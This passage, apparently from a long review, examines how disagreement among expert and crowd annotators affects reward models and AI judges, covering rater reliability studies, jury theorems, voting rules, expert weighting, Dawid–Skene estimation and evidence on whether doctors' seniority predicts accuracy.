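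Leniency mattered much more in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), a study of mental health answers. Three certified psychiatrists practiced with the rubric together for 90 minutes, then separately scored the same 360 chatbot answers to invented messages about problems such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis and ADHD. They scored each answer from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, including correctness, empathy and potential harm.

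Agreement among the psychiatrists was poor. The intraclass correlation, which estimates how much of the variation in ratings reflects differences between the answers rather than differences between raters and random error, ranged from 0.087 to 0.295. Researchers usually call anything below 0.40 poor. The psychiatrists differed most over answers that risked reinforcing hallucinations or supporting suicidal thoughts, where a bad answer could do the most damage. They differed least over ADHD, though the gap was modest, with an average deviation of about 0.60 points for suicidal thoughts and 0.46 for ADHD.

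The psychiatrists agreed least about "boundaries", meaning how clearly an answer states the limits of what an AI can do. Psychiatrist C gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2, including 163 of the 170 that Psychiatrist A gave a 4. Interviews showed that they were applying different standards. C gave high marks only if the chatbot reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional, while A was satisfied if it didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. The average of their scores is about 3, which reflects neither standard.

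Jafari and colleagues also report a Krippendorff's alpha of −0.20 for boundaries. Alpha is a statistic related to kappa that can handle several raters and graded scales. They take the negative value to mean that when one psychiatrist scored high, the others scored low. A simpler explanation is that the psychiatrists differed in how high they scored overall. Alpha would also be negative if one rater gave every answer a 2, another a 3 and a third a 4, although none of them would have ranked any answer above another. C's scores were nearly constant.

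Having the psychiatrists compare pairs of answers would have removed most of this disagreement, but also C's objection that almost none of the answers were acceptable. A Bradley–Terry reward model can't represent that objection because it learns only the differences between answers' scores. Canceling out differences in how harshly experts score can therefore discard meaningful judgments along with the noise.

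Level noise was much larger here than in HealthBench because a five-point scale leaves more room for raters to differ in strictness than a yes-or-no criterion, and because one strict rater has a large effect in a group of three.

Jafari and colleagues doubt that further discussion would help, since it might produce conformity instead of better judgments. One psychiatrist said, "There's no blood test for a good response." Jafari and colleagues argue that each psychiatrist had a coherent clinical philosophy, centered on safety, engagement or culture. That is plausible for boundaries, where the interviews fit the scores closely. But only one psychiatrist held each philosophy, so we can't tell whether it was a school of thought or a personal habit, and the psychiatrists explained their ratings only after they had finished. Whether a chatbot must say that it is an AI is also partly a policy question.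 A developer could decide it openly and then ask psychiatrists only whether an answer complies.

Clinicians showed similar disagreement in tests of VERA-MH, an open-source evaluation of how chatbots handle suicide risk. The *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025) describes an early round with 15 clinicians, in which pairs gave matching ratings 48 percent of the time on whether the chatbot detected the risk and 36 percent of the time on whether it responded appropriately. In a later validation study, *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), the most common of the clinicians' 229 disagreements, at 27.5 percent, was between "Best Practice" and "High Potential for Harm", so averaging the two ratings would produce one that neither clinician gave.

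### Why preferences diverge

Some disagreements have little to do with expertise. Zhang and colleagues studied two datasets labeled by general annotators and found that preferences clearly diverged on 39 percent of pairs of answers in MultiPref and 24 percent in HelpSteer2. Three of the researchers then examined 50 divided pairs from each dataset and assigned each pair one or more causes from a list of ten.

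| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Task:** unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| **Style:** length | 38% | 44% |
| **Style:** format | 20% | 32% |
| **Style:** aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| **Style:** technical level | 10% | 10% |
| **Refusals:** safety | 16% | 0% |
| **Refusals:** what the AI can do | 4% | 4% |
| **Refusals:** answering or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| **Refusals:** two ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
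| **Errors:** false or broken output | 14% | 24% |

These percentages are approximate, since the researchers' agreement about causes had a kappa of just under 0.6, but length came up about twice as often as errors. Doctors may care more about errors, though the MedArena clinicians also cited detail more often than accuracy. A senior cardiologist has no special authority on how long an answer should be. If a developer gives that cardiologist's overall preference extra weight, the reward model learns the cardiologist's taste in writing as well as their medical judgment.

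A standard reward model also can't distinguish between kinds of disagreement. On one panel, nine doctors might think answers A and B are about equally good and choose almost at random, with five happening to pick A. On a second panel, five doctors might firmly believe that A is right and B is dangerous, while the other four firmly believe the opposite. Both panels produce the same nine records, so the fitted gap is 0.22 for both. Yet the first panel would accept either answer, while at least four doctors on the second would consider the chatbot's answer dangerous whichever one it gave.

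Standard reward models favored one answer about as strongly on divided pairs as on others. When Zhang and colleagues tried to identify the divided pairs by looking for small gaps between the two answers' scores, the AUROC was between 0.40 and 0.49, below the 0.5 expected by chance.

Their remedy is to have the reward model predict two numbers for each answer, an average score and a variance. The difference between two answers' scores then follows a bell curve. The part of the curve within 0.5 of zero gives the predicted share of ties, and the parts beyond 1.5 on either side give the shares of strong preferences. If the average difference is zero and the standard deviation is 0.3, the model predicts that 90 percent of people will call it a tie. If the standard deviation is 2, it predicts that only 20 percent will call it a tie and 45 percent will have a strong preference, split evenly between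 the two answers. Training such a model requires annotators to record ties and the strength of their preferences, not just choose between A and B.

These models picked the preferred answer about as accurately as the standard ones and were better at spotting divided pairs, with an AUROC of 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2. A related design that predicts the whole spread of scores reached 0.65 on HelpSteer2, which means it still ranks a divided pair below an undivided one about a third of the time. Using an AI judge instead of a reward model has the same problem. The judge that Zhang and colleagues tested picked a winner in 74 percent of the divided MultiPref pairs and 73 percent of those on which annotators agreed.

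### Asking the same person twice

All of these methods treat each label as a real preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many labels are not, and that developers should check for this before deciding how to combine them. Sometimes people have no opinion and answer only because the task requires it, which survey researchers call a non-attitude. Sometimes they form a preference on the spot from whatever stands out, or they misread the question.

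Ghafouri and colleagues collected 44 cases from the PRISM dataset in which someone rated exactly the same answer more than once and gave scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They judged 25 to be non-attitudes, 14 constructed preferences, 4 measurement errors and only 1 a genuine but unsettled preference. One person rated a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. The researchers selected these cases for their inconsistency, so the 44 don't show how common the problem is. In a wider search of PRISM for pairs of nearly identical items rated by the same person, 20 percent of the pairs had scores at least 15 points apart.

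Inconsistent annotators can change the majority label. In PluriHarms, a dataset of ratings of how harmful various prompts are, removing the less consistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6 percent of prompts. Those annotators had rated prompts about 13 points less harmful on average, and Ghafouri and colleagues take this as a sign that unstable judgments tend to be more permissive. The link between inconsistency and lower ratings may be partly arithmetic, because a person who rates nearly every prompt 100 can't be inconsistent. The reversed verdicts also may not be better, and the researchers leave open whether such filtering improves reward models.

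*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a small test in which ten participants compared the same answers twice, three days apart. They chose the same side in 68 percent of 75 comparisons, and in 59 percent of those where their first preference had been slight. Someone who picks one answer 80 percent of the time would repeat their choice 68 percent of the time. Two people with that same leaning would disagree 32 percent of the time, despite having no difference of opinion. A second doctor's disagreement may therefore sometimes be no more informative than a different answer from the first doctor when asked again.

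Experts also change their minds. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) studied nine experts who scored business proposals on qualities such as innovativeness and market size. When experts rescored some proposals about three months later, only 37.5 percent of the scores stayed the same, though the rest moved by just one point. The reported percentages could come from as few as eight repeated scores, so the figure is rough.

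Lin and colleagues also tested whether experts can explain how they judge, as writing a rubric requires. They asked the experts to write down their criteria, then used these to adjust a language model to imitate each expert. For seven of the nine experts, the model matched their scores less often with their criteria and background than with their background alone, by 13 percentage points in one case. The experts may rely on knowledge they can't put into words, or their criteria, written after the scoring, may have been rationalizations. The method may also have used the criteria poorly, because the model was small and the editing technique was built for inserting facts.

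Repeating a few items is an easy way to find unstable labels, but an expert who labels them consistently can still be wrong. Psychiatrist C would probably have passed this test easily on boundaries.

### Forum AI's procedure

Forum AI, a company that sells evaluations of AI models on sensitive topics, settles disagreements between experts first by seniority and then, if necessary, by majority vote. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company produces the labels for its automated judges. Senior experts help develop written standards, which other experts apply independently. When those experts disagree about an item, a senior expert decides. If they keep disagreeing about the same standard, the company rewrites it. Where reasonable experts hold deeply different views, a larger group considers the item under the same guidelines and takes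 a majority vote if it can't agree.

If a senior expert decides which disagreements are reasonable, they could mistake a real controversy for a junior colleague's error and settle it before the larger group sees it. The leading throat surgeons who defended tonsillectomy might well have done this.

The company has so far published results on how AI models report the news, but not on medicine. Two experts labeled each test set. The table shows how well they agreed (alpha) and how well the AI judge reproduced the final labels (F1). F1 combines the share of the judge's positive calls that are right with the share of actual positives it finds, and a perfect score is 1.

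| Question | Experts' alpha | AI judge's F1 |
|---|---|---|
| What type of source is this? | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Does a state control the outlet? | 0.69 | 0.97 |
| Is the answer politically neutral? | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Which way does it lean? | 0.65 | 0.79 |

The last alpha is below the company's minimum of 0.67, and the figure for state control has a wide 95 percent confidence interval, from 0.52 to 0.83. Even so, these experts agreed far more than the psychiatrists did. Their questions were probably easier, since telling a scholarly source from a commercial one requires little judgment about values. The company also revises its standards until experts can apply them consistently, which supports settling policy questions before collecting labels. The F1 scores show that the judge can reproduce the experts' final labels, including the senior experts' rulings, but those labels could still be wrong.

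Goldfarb and colleagues also compared Forum AI's judge, which had the experts' standards to work from, with two AI coding agents that had to devise their own. On identifying bad sources, the judge's kappa with the experts was 0.79, while the agents' kappas were 0.03 and 0.30. But the agents were partly guessing what the experts meant by a bad source.

The company has a commercial interest in these results. According to Axios' *Campbell Brown co-launches Forum AI* (2025), it charges a monthly fee for evaluations and also sells training data to AI companies. Its investors include the venture fund of Perplexity, an AI search company, and some of its experts receive pay or own shares in it. Goldfarb, the paper's first author, is a co-founder. These ties are in tension with the paper's argument that evaluators must be visibly independent of the companies they evaluate. Goldfarb and colleagues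 are more candid about the labels. They acknowledge that an equally qualified panel might have produced different ones and that a single label can hide meaningful ambiguity, and they plan to start marking disputed items.

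## What theory says about counting and weighting experts

Forum AI uses a majority vote when its experts can't agree. The best-known mathematical argument for majority voting is the jury theorem, which the French mathematician and philosopher Condorcet published in 1785.

### Counting votes on a factual question

Condorcet's jury theorem concerns questions with two possible answers, one of them correct. It assumes that every voter has the same probability p of choosing correctly and that voters err independently, so one doctor's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. If p is above one-half, adding voters makes a correct majority more likely, and its probability approaches 1 as the group grows. If p is below one-half, that probability falls toward zero. According to *Probabilistic Aspects of Voting, Intransitivity and Manipulation* (2020), Condorcet used the first result to argue for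 letting more people take part in decisions.

In a panel of nine, the majority is right when at least five doctors are:

P = Σ C(9,k) p^k (1−p)^(9−k), for k from 5 to 9

Here C(9,k) is the number of ways to choose k doctors out of nine. If each doctor is right 60 percent of the time, the sum is 0.73, which is the probability that the majority is right. With 101 such doctors, the majority is right 98 percent of the time. But if each doctor is right only 40 percent of the time, the majority of nine is right 27 percent of the time and the majority of 101 only 2 percent. Accuracy can be that low when a profession has learned something false. If the surgeons who promoted tonsillectomy were wrong, adding more surgeons with the same training would have made a wrong majority verdict more likely.

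The doctors need not be equally good. *More, better or different?* (2024) reviews versions of the theorem that use the voters' average accuracy, although the average alone doesn't determine how often the majority is right. If five of the nine doctors are always right and the other four are right 10 percent of the time, the average is still 60 percent, but the majority is always right.

The theorem describes a panel's long-run record, but a developer looking at a single 5–4 vote needs to know how likely that majority is to be right. Suppose both answers were equally likely before the vote. Each vote for A then multiplies the odds that A is correct by p/(1−p), and each vote for B divides them by the same amount, which follows from a derivation in *Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (2020). Opposing votes cancel, so only the margin matters. If each doctor is right 60 percent of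 the time, p/(1−p) is 1.5, and a 5–4 vote for A gives a 60 percent chance that A is correct, the same as a single doctor's opinion would. A 55–44 vote has a margin of 11 and gives 99 percent.

Pooled Bradley–Terry training would nonetheless produce the same gap of 0.22 for both panels, because five-ninths of the doctors chose A in each.

### When doctors share mistakes

Doctors read the same textbooks and follow the same guidelines, so their errors are not independent. *A Law of Large Numbers for Weighted Majority* describes a case in which the majority is only as likely to be right as each individual voter, however many people vote. This would happen, for instance, if everyone copied one colleague. *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) lists discussion, shared sources of information and strategic voting as causes of correlated votes, and notes that extra voters add little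 when the correlation is high.

Weaker correlation can do damage that is harder to see. Suppose that on 80 percent of questions each doctor is right 70 percent of the time. The other 20 percent are misleading, perhaps because the standard textbook is wrong, and on those each doctor is right only 20 percent of the time. Within each kind of question, doctors err independently. Average accuracy is still 60 percent, and a majority of nine is right 72 percent of the time, almost the same as before. But the chance that a majority is right now depends on its size in a quite different way.

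| Vote | Majority is right, independent errors | Majority is right, some misleading questions |
|---|---|---|
| 5–4 | 60% | 66% |
| 6–3 | 77% | 80% |
| 7–2 | 88% | 77% |
| 8–1 | 94% | 67% |
| 9–0 | 97% | 55% |

A larger majority is always stronger evidence when errors are independent. In this example, however, some questions are misleading, and a unanimous panel is right less often than one that splits 5–4, even though the correlation between any two doctors' errors is only 0.17. This is because unanimous votes are more common on the misleading questions, where they are nearly always wrong. Hiring more doctors would not solve the problem, since a very large panel would get every misleading question wrong and so could never be right more than 80 percent of the time.

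A developer could not learn any of this from the votes alone. If doctors got the unusual questions right 80 percent of the time instead of 20, the panel would produce exactly the same mix of split and unanimous votes, but its unanimous verdicts would be right more than 99.9 percent of the time. To tell the two panels apart, the developer would need some questions with known answers.

### What pooled comparisons add up to

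Chatbots can give many different answers, and with three or more options, a reward model trained on pooled judgments may not follow the majority. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with five voters choosing between colors. Suppose instead that two doctors rank three treatments R, G, B, and three other doctors rank them B, R, G.

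If every doctor compares every pair, the data contain 15 comparisons. A majority prefers B to each alternative, by 3–2 in both cases. But R beats G 5–0, so R has the most total wins, with 7 to B's 6 and G's 2. The Borda count ranks options by total wins, and a pooled Bradley–Terry model produces the same order. With G's score set to 0, the best-fitting scores are about 1.55 for R and 1.24 for B. The model therefore predicts that 58 percent of doctors prefer R to B, when only 40 percent do.

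*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey by Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), includes a short proof of why this happens. Training raises an answer's score if the answer won more comparisons than the model predicts, and lowers it if it won fewer. The scores stop changing when predicted and actual wins match for every answer. Since a higher score always means more predicted wins, the answer with the most actual wins must have the highest score. The proof assumes that the model can give each answer any score and that developers are even-handed in choosing which answers to compare.

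The result therefore depends on which answers are in the comparison. Without G, B would beat R 3–2 and score 0.41 higher. Adding G puts R ahead, although no doctor has changed their mind about R and B. If the chatbot wrote three versions of G, R's lead would grow to 17 wins against 12. Halpern and colleagues point out that language models often produce several wordings of one answer. They describe a remedy that gives less weight to answers with many near-duplicates, though somebody still has to define how similar two answers must be to count as near-duplicates.

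If the doctors disagree about values, R is a reasonable compromise, because nobody ranks it last and two doctors rank B last. If one treatment really is best, the better guess depends on how accurate the doctors are. Suppose all six rankings are equally likely beforehand, and each comparison is right with the same probability, independently of the others. If that probability is 55 percent, R has a 44 percent chance of being the best treatment and B has a 40 percent chance. If it is 70 percent, B has a 62 percent chance and R has a 37 percent chance. The Borda count can therefore be the better guide when individual judgments are weak.

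### Theorems that seem to conflict

If all five doctors prefer R to G, a reward model should score R higher. The Borda count guarantees this, but a real reward model may not, because it computes scores from features of the text, and changing one answer's score changes others. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies reward models whose score is a weighted sum of fixed features. It proves that pooled Bradley–Terry training of these models can violate a unanimous preference. The training can also fail to return the majority's ranking, even when some choice of weights would produce it.

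In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) give an example of how this can happen with one voter. Suppose the voter is a doctor who cares about two features, detail and caution, and gives caution twice as much weight as detail. Answer 1 scores 1 on detail and 0 on caution, answer 2 scores 0 on both, and answer 3 scores −0.1 on detail and 0.1 on caution. The doctor ranks answer 1 first, answer 3 second and answer 2 last. Suppose also that the reward model's weights are limited in size. Two of the three comparisons involve answer 1, which differs from the others mainly in detail, so training puts nearly all the weight on detail. The reward model then ranks answer 3 below answer 2, although the doctor prefers answer 3.

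With several doctors, disagreement can limit the gaps between scores. A large gap in favor of one side increases the loss on the other side's records, so training keeps the gaps small and puts them where they reduce the total loss most. Hollender and Kraiczy show that unanimity can still fail with more flexible reward models, including when the score is a polynomial of any fixed degree or comes from a small neural network with one hidden layer and bounded parameters. Unanimity does hold for weighted sums if the comparisons cover every direction in feature space evenly, under some further assumptions, but the majority's ranking can still lose.

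Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) proved in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* that standard training follows majority preferences if each pair of answers has at most one label. For example, an answer that a majority prefers to each alternative gets the highest score. They offer this as a reason the method works well in practice, since developers usually collect only one label per pair.

The two results are compatible because they rest on different assumptions. Ge and colleagues assume that developers know every doctor's complete ranking but that the reward model must compute scores from fixed features. Xiao and colleagues let each answer have its own score and define the majority by the labels on record, so a single label counts as a 100 percent majority regardless of what other doctors think.

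The example of the five doctors shows how weak that guarantee can be. Suppose a developer asks one randomly chosen doctor about each pair. R always beats G, and B beats each of the other two with a probability of 60 percent. B wins both of its comparisons 36 percent of the time, and R wins both of its own 40 percent of the time. In the remaining 24 percent of cases, each treatment wins once. B therefore comes first only about a third of the time, even though the majority of doctors prefer it and training follows the recorded labels faithfully.

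When several doctors have labeled each pair, a developer can take a majority vote on each pair before training. Xiao and colleagues show that this restores majority consistency. The reward model then ranks answers by how many majority contests they win, a method called the Copeland rule, so B comes first. As described earlier, however, a 3–2 vote and a 5–0 vote leave the same record.

| Labels used for training | How the model sets scores | What can happen |
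|---|---|---|
| Every doctor's label | Freely for each answer | Follows the Borda count, so it respects unanimity but can overrule a majority |
| Every doctor's label | From fixed features | Can overrule even a unanimous panel |
| Majority label for each pair | Freely for each answer | Follows the Copeland rule |
| Majority label for each pair | From fixed features | Follows the majority's ranking if the features allow it, but can overrule a unanimous panel |
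| One doctor's label for each pair | Freely for each answer | Follows the recorded labels, which may not match the profession's majority |

Ge and colleagues designed a rule that satisfies both requirements. It fills the ranking from the top, choosing for each position the answer with the most majority wins among those the features allow there, and never contradicts a unanimous preference. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents a practical algorithm that produced fewer violations than Bradley–Terry training on synthetic and real preference data. Ge and colleagues stress that their results are theoretical, and argue that such requirements matter most when people legitimately differ in their values. For a purely factual question, how often a rule finds the right answer matters more.

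Some sets of preferences cannot be represented by giving each answer a single score. Suppose two-thirds of doctors prefer answer R to G, two-thirds prefer G to B and two-thirds prefer B to R, which can happen even if each doctor is perfectly consistent. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) explain the problem in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*. In a Bradley–Terry model, each two-thirds majority implies a score gap of ln 2, so the three gaps should add up to 3 ln 2. But they must add up to zero, because going from R to G to B and back to R ends at the starting score. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry model therefore gives all three answers the same score. Maura-Rivero and colleagues propose instead training the chatbot to choose between such answers at random, with probabilities based on the majority margins. That may be fair when values conflict, but the answer to a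 patient's factual question would depend on chance.

Vote counts also leave out how much people care. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) calculated how much this can reduce the average benefit when users differ. Suppose people choose a perfect answer over a worthless one 99.3 percent of the time, and more randomly when the two are closer in value. If each user supplies only one comparison, any training method achieves less than 40 percent of the best possible average benefit in its worst-case population. A later paper, *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, finds that standard training comes close to the best possible average when the compared answers resemble what the model would write, and that the loss is moderate unless the mismatch is extreme.

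### How much a better doctor should count

A simple majority gives a doctor who is right 70 percent of the time the same say as one who is right 60 percent of the time. To find better weights, write p for each doctor's accuracy and assume again that errors are independent and that A and B were equally likely beforehand. If A is correct, the probability of the recorded votes is the product of p for every doctor who chose A and 1−p for every doctor who chose B. If B is correct, the two terms change places. Dividing the first product by the second and taking the logarithm gives

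ln(odds that A is correct) = Σ ln(p/(1−p)) over doctors who chose A − Σ ln(p/(1−p)) over doctors who chose B

Each vote should therefore have a weight of ln(p/(1−p)). No other rule can be right more often, because this one always picks the more probable answer. Economists usually credit the result to Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush.

The weight is 0 for a doctor who is right half the time, 0.41 at 60 percent, 0.85 at 70 percent and 2.20 at 90 percent. A doctor who is right 90 percent of the time outweighs five who are right 60 percent of the time, but not six. At 40 percent the weight is −0.41, so the doctor's vote counts for the other answer. Giving specialists a double vote, as in the earlier example of seniority weighting, would be right if they were correct about 69 percent of the time and everyone else 60 percent, but it takes evidence to show whether senior doctors are more accurate.

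Suppose the five doctors on the panel of nine who prefer A are right 60 percent of the time and the four who prefer B are right 70 percent of the time. A gets 5 × 0.405 = 2.03 and B gets 4 × 0.847 = 3.39, so the weighted vote reverses the majority. The difference of 1.36 corresponds to an 80 percent probability that B is correct. A developer could store that probability as a soft label instead of recording B as certainly correct.

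Weighting can reverse a decision in this way, but over many questions it would improve this panel's accuracy only slightly. A simple majority of these nine doctors is right 82.0 percent of the time, and the best possible weighting raises that to 83.4 percent. Swapping the weights would do much more harm. If the developer gave the weaker five a weight of 0.85 and the stronger four 0.41, perhaps because the five had more impressive titles, accuracy would fall to 73.5 percent. Equal votes are therefore a sensible default unless the developer has good evidence about who is more accurate.

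That evidence can be hard to get. On this panel, the verdict switches from A to B once the four doctors' accuracy passes 62.4 percent, only 2.4 points above that of the five. Measuring one doctor's accuracy to within 2.4 points, with 95 percent confidence, would take about 1,600 questions with known answers. A 100-question test has a margin of error of almost 10 points.

The weights don't have to be perfect, however. *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* finds that, for large groups whose members' accuracy is unknown, the theorem is very unlikely to hold without weights but almost certain to hold with weights that are sufficiently correlated with competence.

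Shared mistakes are a more serious problem, because the formula assumes that experts err independently. Suppose the four doctors who prefer B trained at the same hospital and always vote alike. Together they provide only one doctor's worth of evidence, or 0.85, and A wins with 2.03. *Elements of Game Theory* (2015) reports that these weights have also worked best in experiments where voters were only partly independent, so moderate correlation may be tolerable. But specialists' errors are likely to be correlated, because specialists tend to have trained with a small circle of colleagues.

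### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

If nobody knows the correct answers, a developer can still try to infer each expert's accuracy from who agrees with whom. Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published the standard method in 1979. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) explains that they wanted to estimate patients' true responses from recorded answers.

Agreement can help a developer estimate accuracy because accurate doctors tend to agree with one another, while careless ones agree with others only about as often as chance would predict. Suppose that three doctors, X, Y and Z, answer 1,000 yes-or-no questions and are right 90, 70 and 60 percent of the time, but the developer doesn't know these rates. If their errors are independent, all three will agree on about 390 questions. X will disagree with the other two on about 150 questions, Y on 190 and Z on 270.

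The Dawid–Skene procedure, which *DAiSEE* (2016) sets out in four steps, would use these counts as follows.

1. Estimate the correct answer to each question, for instance by majority vote.
2. Treat those answers as correct and calculate each doctor's accuracy. X agrees with the majority on 850 questions, Y on 810 and Z on 730, so the first estimates are 85, 81 and 73 percent.
3. Estimate the answers again, giving more weight to the doctors who now seem more accurate. This produces a probability for each answer instead of a firm verdict. When Y and Z outvote X, the probability that they are right is now 67 percent.
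4. Recalculate each doctor's accuracy from these probabilities, and repeat until the estimates stop changing.

In this example the estimates move slowly toward the true values of 90, 70 and 60 percent. By then, when X disagrees with both colleagues, the method gives X a 72 percent chance of being right, whereas a majority vote would pick the answer Y and Z gave.

The full method also estimates how common each correct answer is, and it gives each doctor separate error rates for the two kinds of mistake. *Ensemble learning using individual neonatal data for seizure detection* (2022) applies the method to computer models that look for seizures in newborns. It expresses the error rates as sensitivity, the share of real seizures that a model detects, and specificity, the share of seizure-free recordings that it correctly passes. The probability that a seizure is real is proportional to how common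 seizures are, multiplied by the probability that each model would have given the label it did if the seizure were real. A related method, GLAD, described in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), also estimates how hard each question is.

Three raters are enough under suitable assumptions, as *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) shows, provided that each of them is informative. In the simple case above, some algebra explains why. Write x for 2p−1, which is 0 for a doctor who guesses and 1 for one who is always right. If two doctors agree on a share a of the questions, then 2a−1 equals the product of their x values. X and Y agree 66 percent of the time, X and Z 58 percent, and Y and Z 54 percent. The three products are therefore 0.32, 0.16 and 0.08, and X's value follows from

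x² = (0.32 × 0.16) / 0.08 = 0.64

So x is either 0.8, which means X is right 90 percent of the time, or −0.8, which means X is right only 10 percent of the time. Doctors who are right 10, 30 and 40 percent of the time would agree with one another exactly as often as these three do. Starting from a majority vote leads the procedure to the solution in which the doctors are more accurate, and that solution is correct only if the majority is usually right. The repeated steps can also stop at estimates that are not the best fit overall.

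Shared mistakes can ruin the method. Suppose doctors Y and Z are each right 60 percent of the time but trained together and always give the same answer, while X is still right 90 percent of the time. The same algebra now gives an estimated accuracy of 100 percent for Y and Z and 58 percent for X. This error could easily favor a profession's leading school of thought.

### Trusting, ignoring and reversing experts

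The Dawid–Skene method needs several doctors to answer the same questions, but preference datasets often have only one label per pair. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) estimates each doctor's reliability while training the reward model, so doctors don't have to judge the same pairs. It uses the earlier formula, σ(b(r_A − r_B)), with a separate b for each doctor, but calls b a trust value and allows it to be negative. A negative b means the doctor tends to choose the lower-scoring answer, so training counts each of their votes for the answer they rejected.

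The scores and trust values change together during training. A doctor's trust value, b, rises if the doctor chooses the higher-scoring answer more often than the model predicts, and falls if the doctor chooses it less often. Because the doctors share a single reward model, one doctor's choices also change the scores of similar answers that other doctors judged, even when they label different pairs.

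This creates the same ambiguity as the square root did. The predicted probability depends only on b multiplied by the gap. The prediction is 73 percent whether b is 0.5 and the gap is 2 or b is −0.5 and the gap is −2, because the product is 1 in both cases. A developer could therefore reverse the sign of every score and every trust value and fit all the data equally well. If most doctors are reliable, the reversed version gives the worst answers the highest scores and makes those doctors appear consistently wrong. Collecting more labels can't show which version is right, and a chatbot trained on the wrong one would learn to give the worst answers.

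Hosseini and colleagues resolve the ambiguity by choosing where training starts. They set every score to zero and every trust value to the same positive number. The first training step then weights all experts equally, as in ordinary pooled training, so the larger side determines which way the scores point. Later steps raise the trust in experts who agree with that direction and lower it for those who don't. The method therefore needs reliable experts to outnumber consistently wrong ones.

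The researchers tested this with simulated experts whose true reliability they knew. Each row below summarizes 200 runs with four experts. A run counted as a success if the learned scores correlated clearly with the true ones.

| Experts | Success, scores start at zero | Success, large random starting scores |
|---|---|---|
| 3 reliable, 1 random | 100% | 18% |
| 3 reliable, 1 always reversed | 100% | 36% |
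| 1 reliable, 3 always reversed | 0% | 62.5% |

With ten experts, the method succeeded about 99 percent of the time when reliable experts outnumbered reversed ones. It did no better than chance when the groups were the same size, and learned the reversed scores when reliable experts were in the minority.

The trust values also helped simulated robots learn. In one task, a robot arm had to sweep an object into a hole, and one of the four simulated experts always preferred the worse attempt. The method succeeded about 85 percent of the time, compared with nearly zero for training that gave every expert equal weight and 100 percent for a robot that learned from the true reward. When the fourth expert chose at random instead, the other methods also learned, and the advantage was smaller. On a walking task with two reliable experts, two random ones and one with reversed preferences, the method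 scored about 950, while a version based on Dawid–Skene reached about 850 before becoming unstable.

These experiments suit the method unusually well because they have a single true reward and the bad experts are wrong in a consistent way. Doctors, by contrast, are rarely wrong about everything. A heart specialist may be excellent on blood thinners and poor on depression, but the method gives each expert one trust value for all questions. When Hosseini and colleagues simulated an expert who reversed only some choices at random, the method mostly learned to ignore that expert, which is safer.

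The greater danger is a minority that disagrees for good reason. Suppose five doctors consistently worry more about strokes and four worry more about bleeding. The method could learn a negative trust value for the four, and their votes against the blood thinner would then count as votes for it. A simple majority vote would overrule the four but wouldn't reverse their votes. Hosseini and colleagues themselves warn that reversing dissenters' votes could override valid preferences when people hold different values. It could also override correct judgments on a factual question if most of a profession is wrong. If someone had trained such a model on the tonsillectomy dispute, with supporters of the operation in the majority, it might have counted each skeptic's objection as a reason to operate.

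A few questions with known answers would remove the ambiguity in easy cases. If a doctor is right either 90 percent or 10 percent of the time, five such questions are enough to tell which with 99 percent probability. Telling a doctor who is right 60 percent of the time from one who is right 40 percent of the time takes about 130 questions for the same confidence.

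## Testing expert judgment against outcomes

Many medical judgments can be checked against a known answer, although the answer may come years later. A biopsy can show whether a suspicious mole was cancer, and a randomized trial can show whether a treatment that doctors have recommended for decades works. Researchers have used such answers to compare senior doctors with junior ones and groups with individuals. They have also found hundreds of accepted practices that failed a later trial.

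### Years in practice

Seniority weighting assumes that doctors' judgment improves with time. Choudhry, Fletcher and Soumerai (2005), in *Systematic Review*, collected 62 evaluations, from 59 articles, of how doctors' age or years in practice related to the quality of their work. In 32 (52 percent), longer experience went with worse performance on every measure, and in another 13 it went with worse performance on some measures and was unrelated to others. Thirteen found no link, two found that performance rose early in a career and then fell, and only two found that more experienced doctors performed better.

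The pattern was stronger for some measures than for others:

| What the evaluation measured | Evaluations | Worse with experience on some or all measures |
|---|---|---|
| Medical knowledge | 12 | 12 |
| Following standards for diagnosis, screening and prevention | 24 | 15 |
| Following standards for treatment | 19 | 14 |
| Patients' health | 7 | 4 |

Most of these evaluations compared doctors with an exam or a guideline, so they can't show whom to trust when the guideline is in dispute. A doctor who rightly ignores a bad guideline scores worse than one who follows it. Some studies avoid this problem by asking about treatments whose value trials had already settled. In one survey of 1,211 doctors, those under 40 were more likely to believe in heart attack drugs that trials had shown to save lives, and less likely to believe in preventive lidocaine, which trials had discredited. Choudhry and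 colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that doctors form their habits in training and don't update them regularly.

The seven evaluations of patients' health are a more direct test, but three of them found no effect. In the strongest, which covered 39,007 heart attack patients, mortality rose by 0.5 percent for every year since the doctor had left medical school. The standard error was 0.27 percent, so the true figure could be close to zero. Choudhry and colleagues also warn that studies finding no link may have been less likely to be published.

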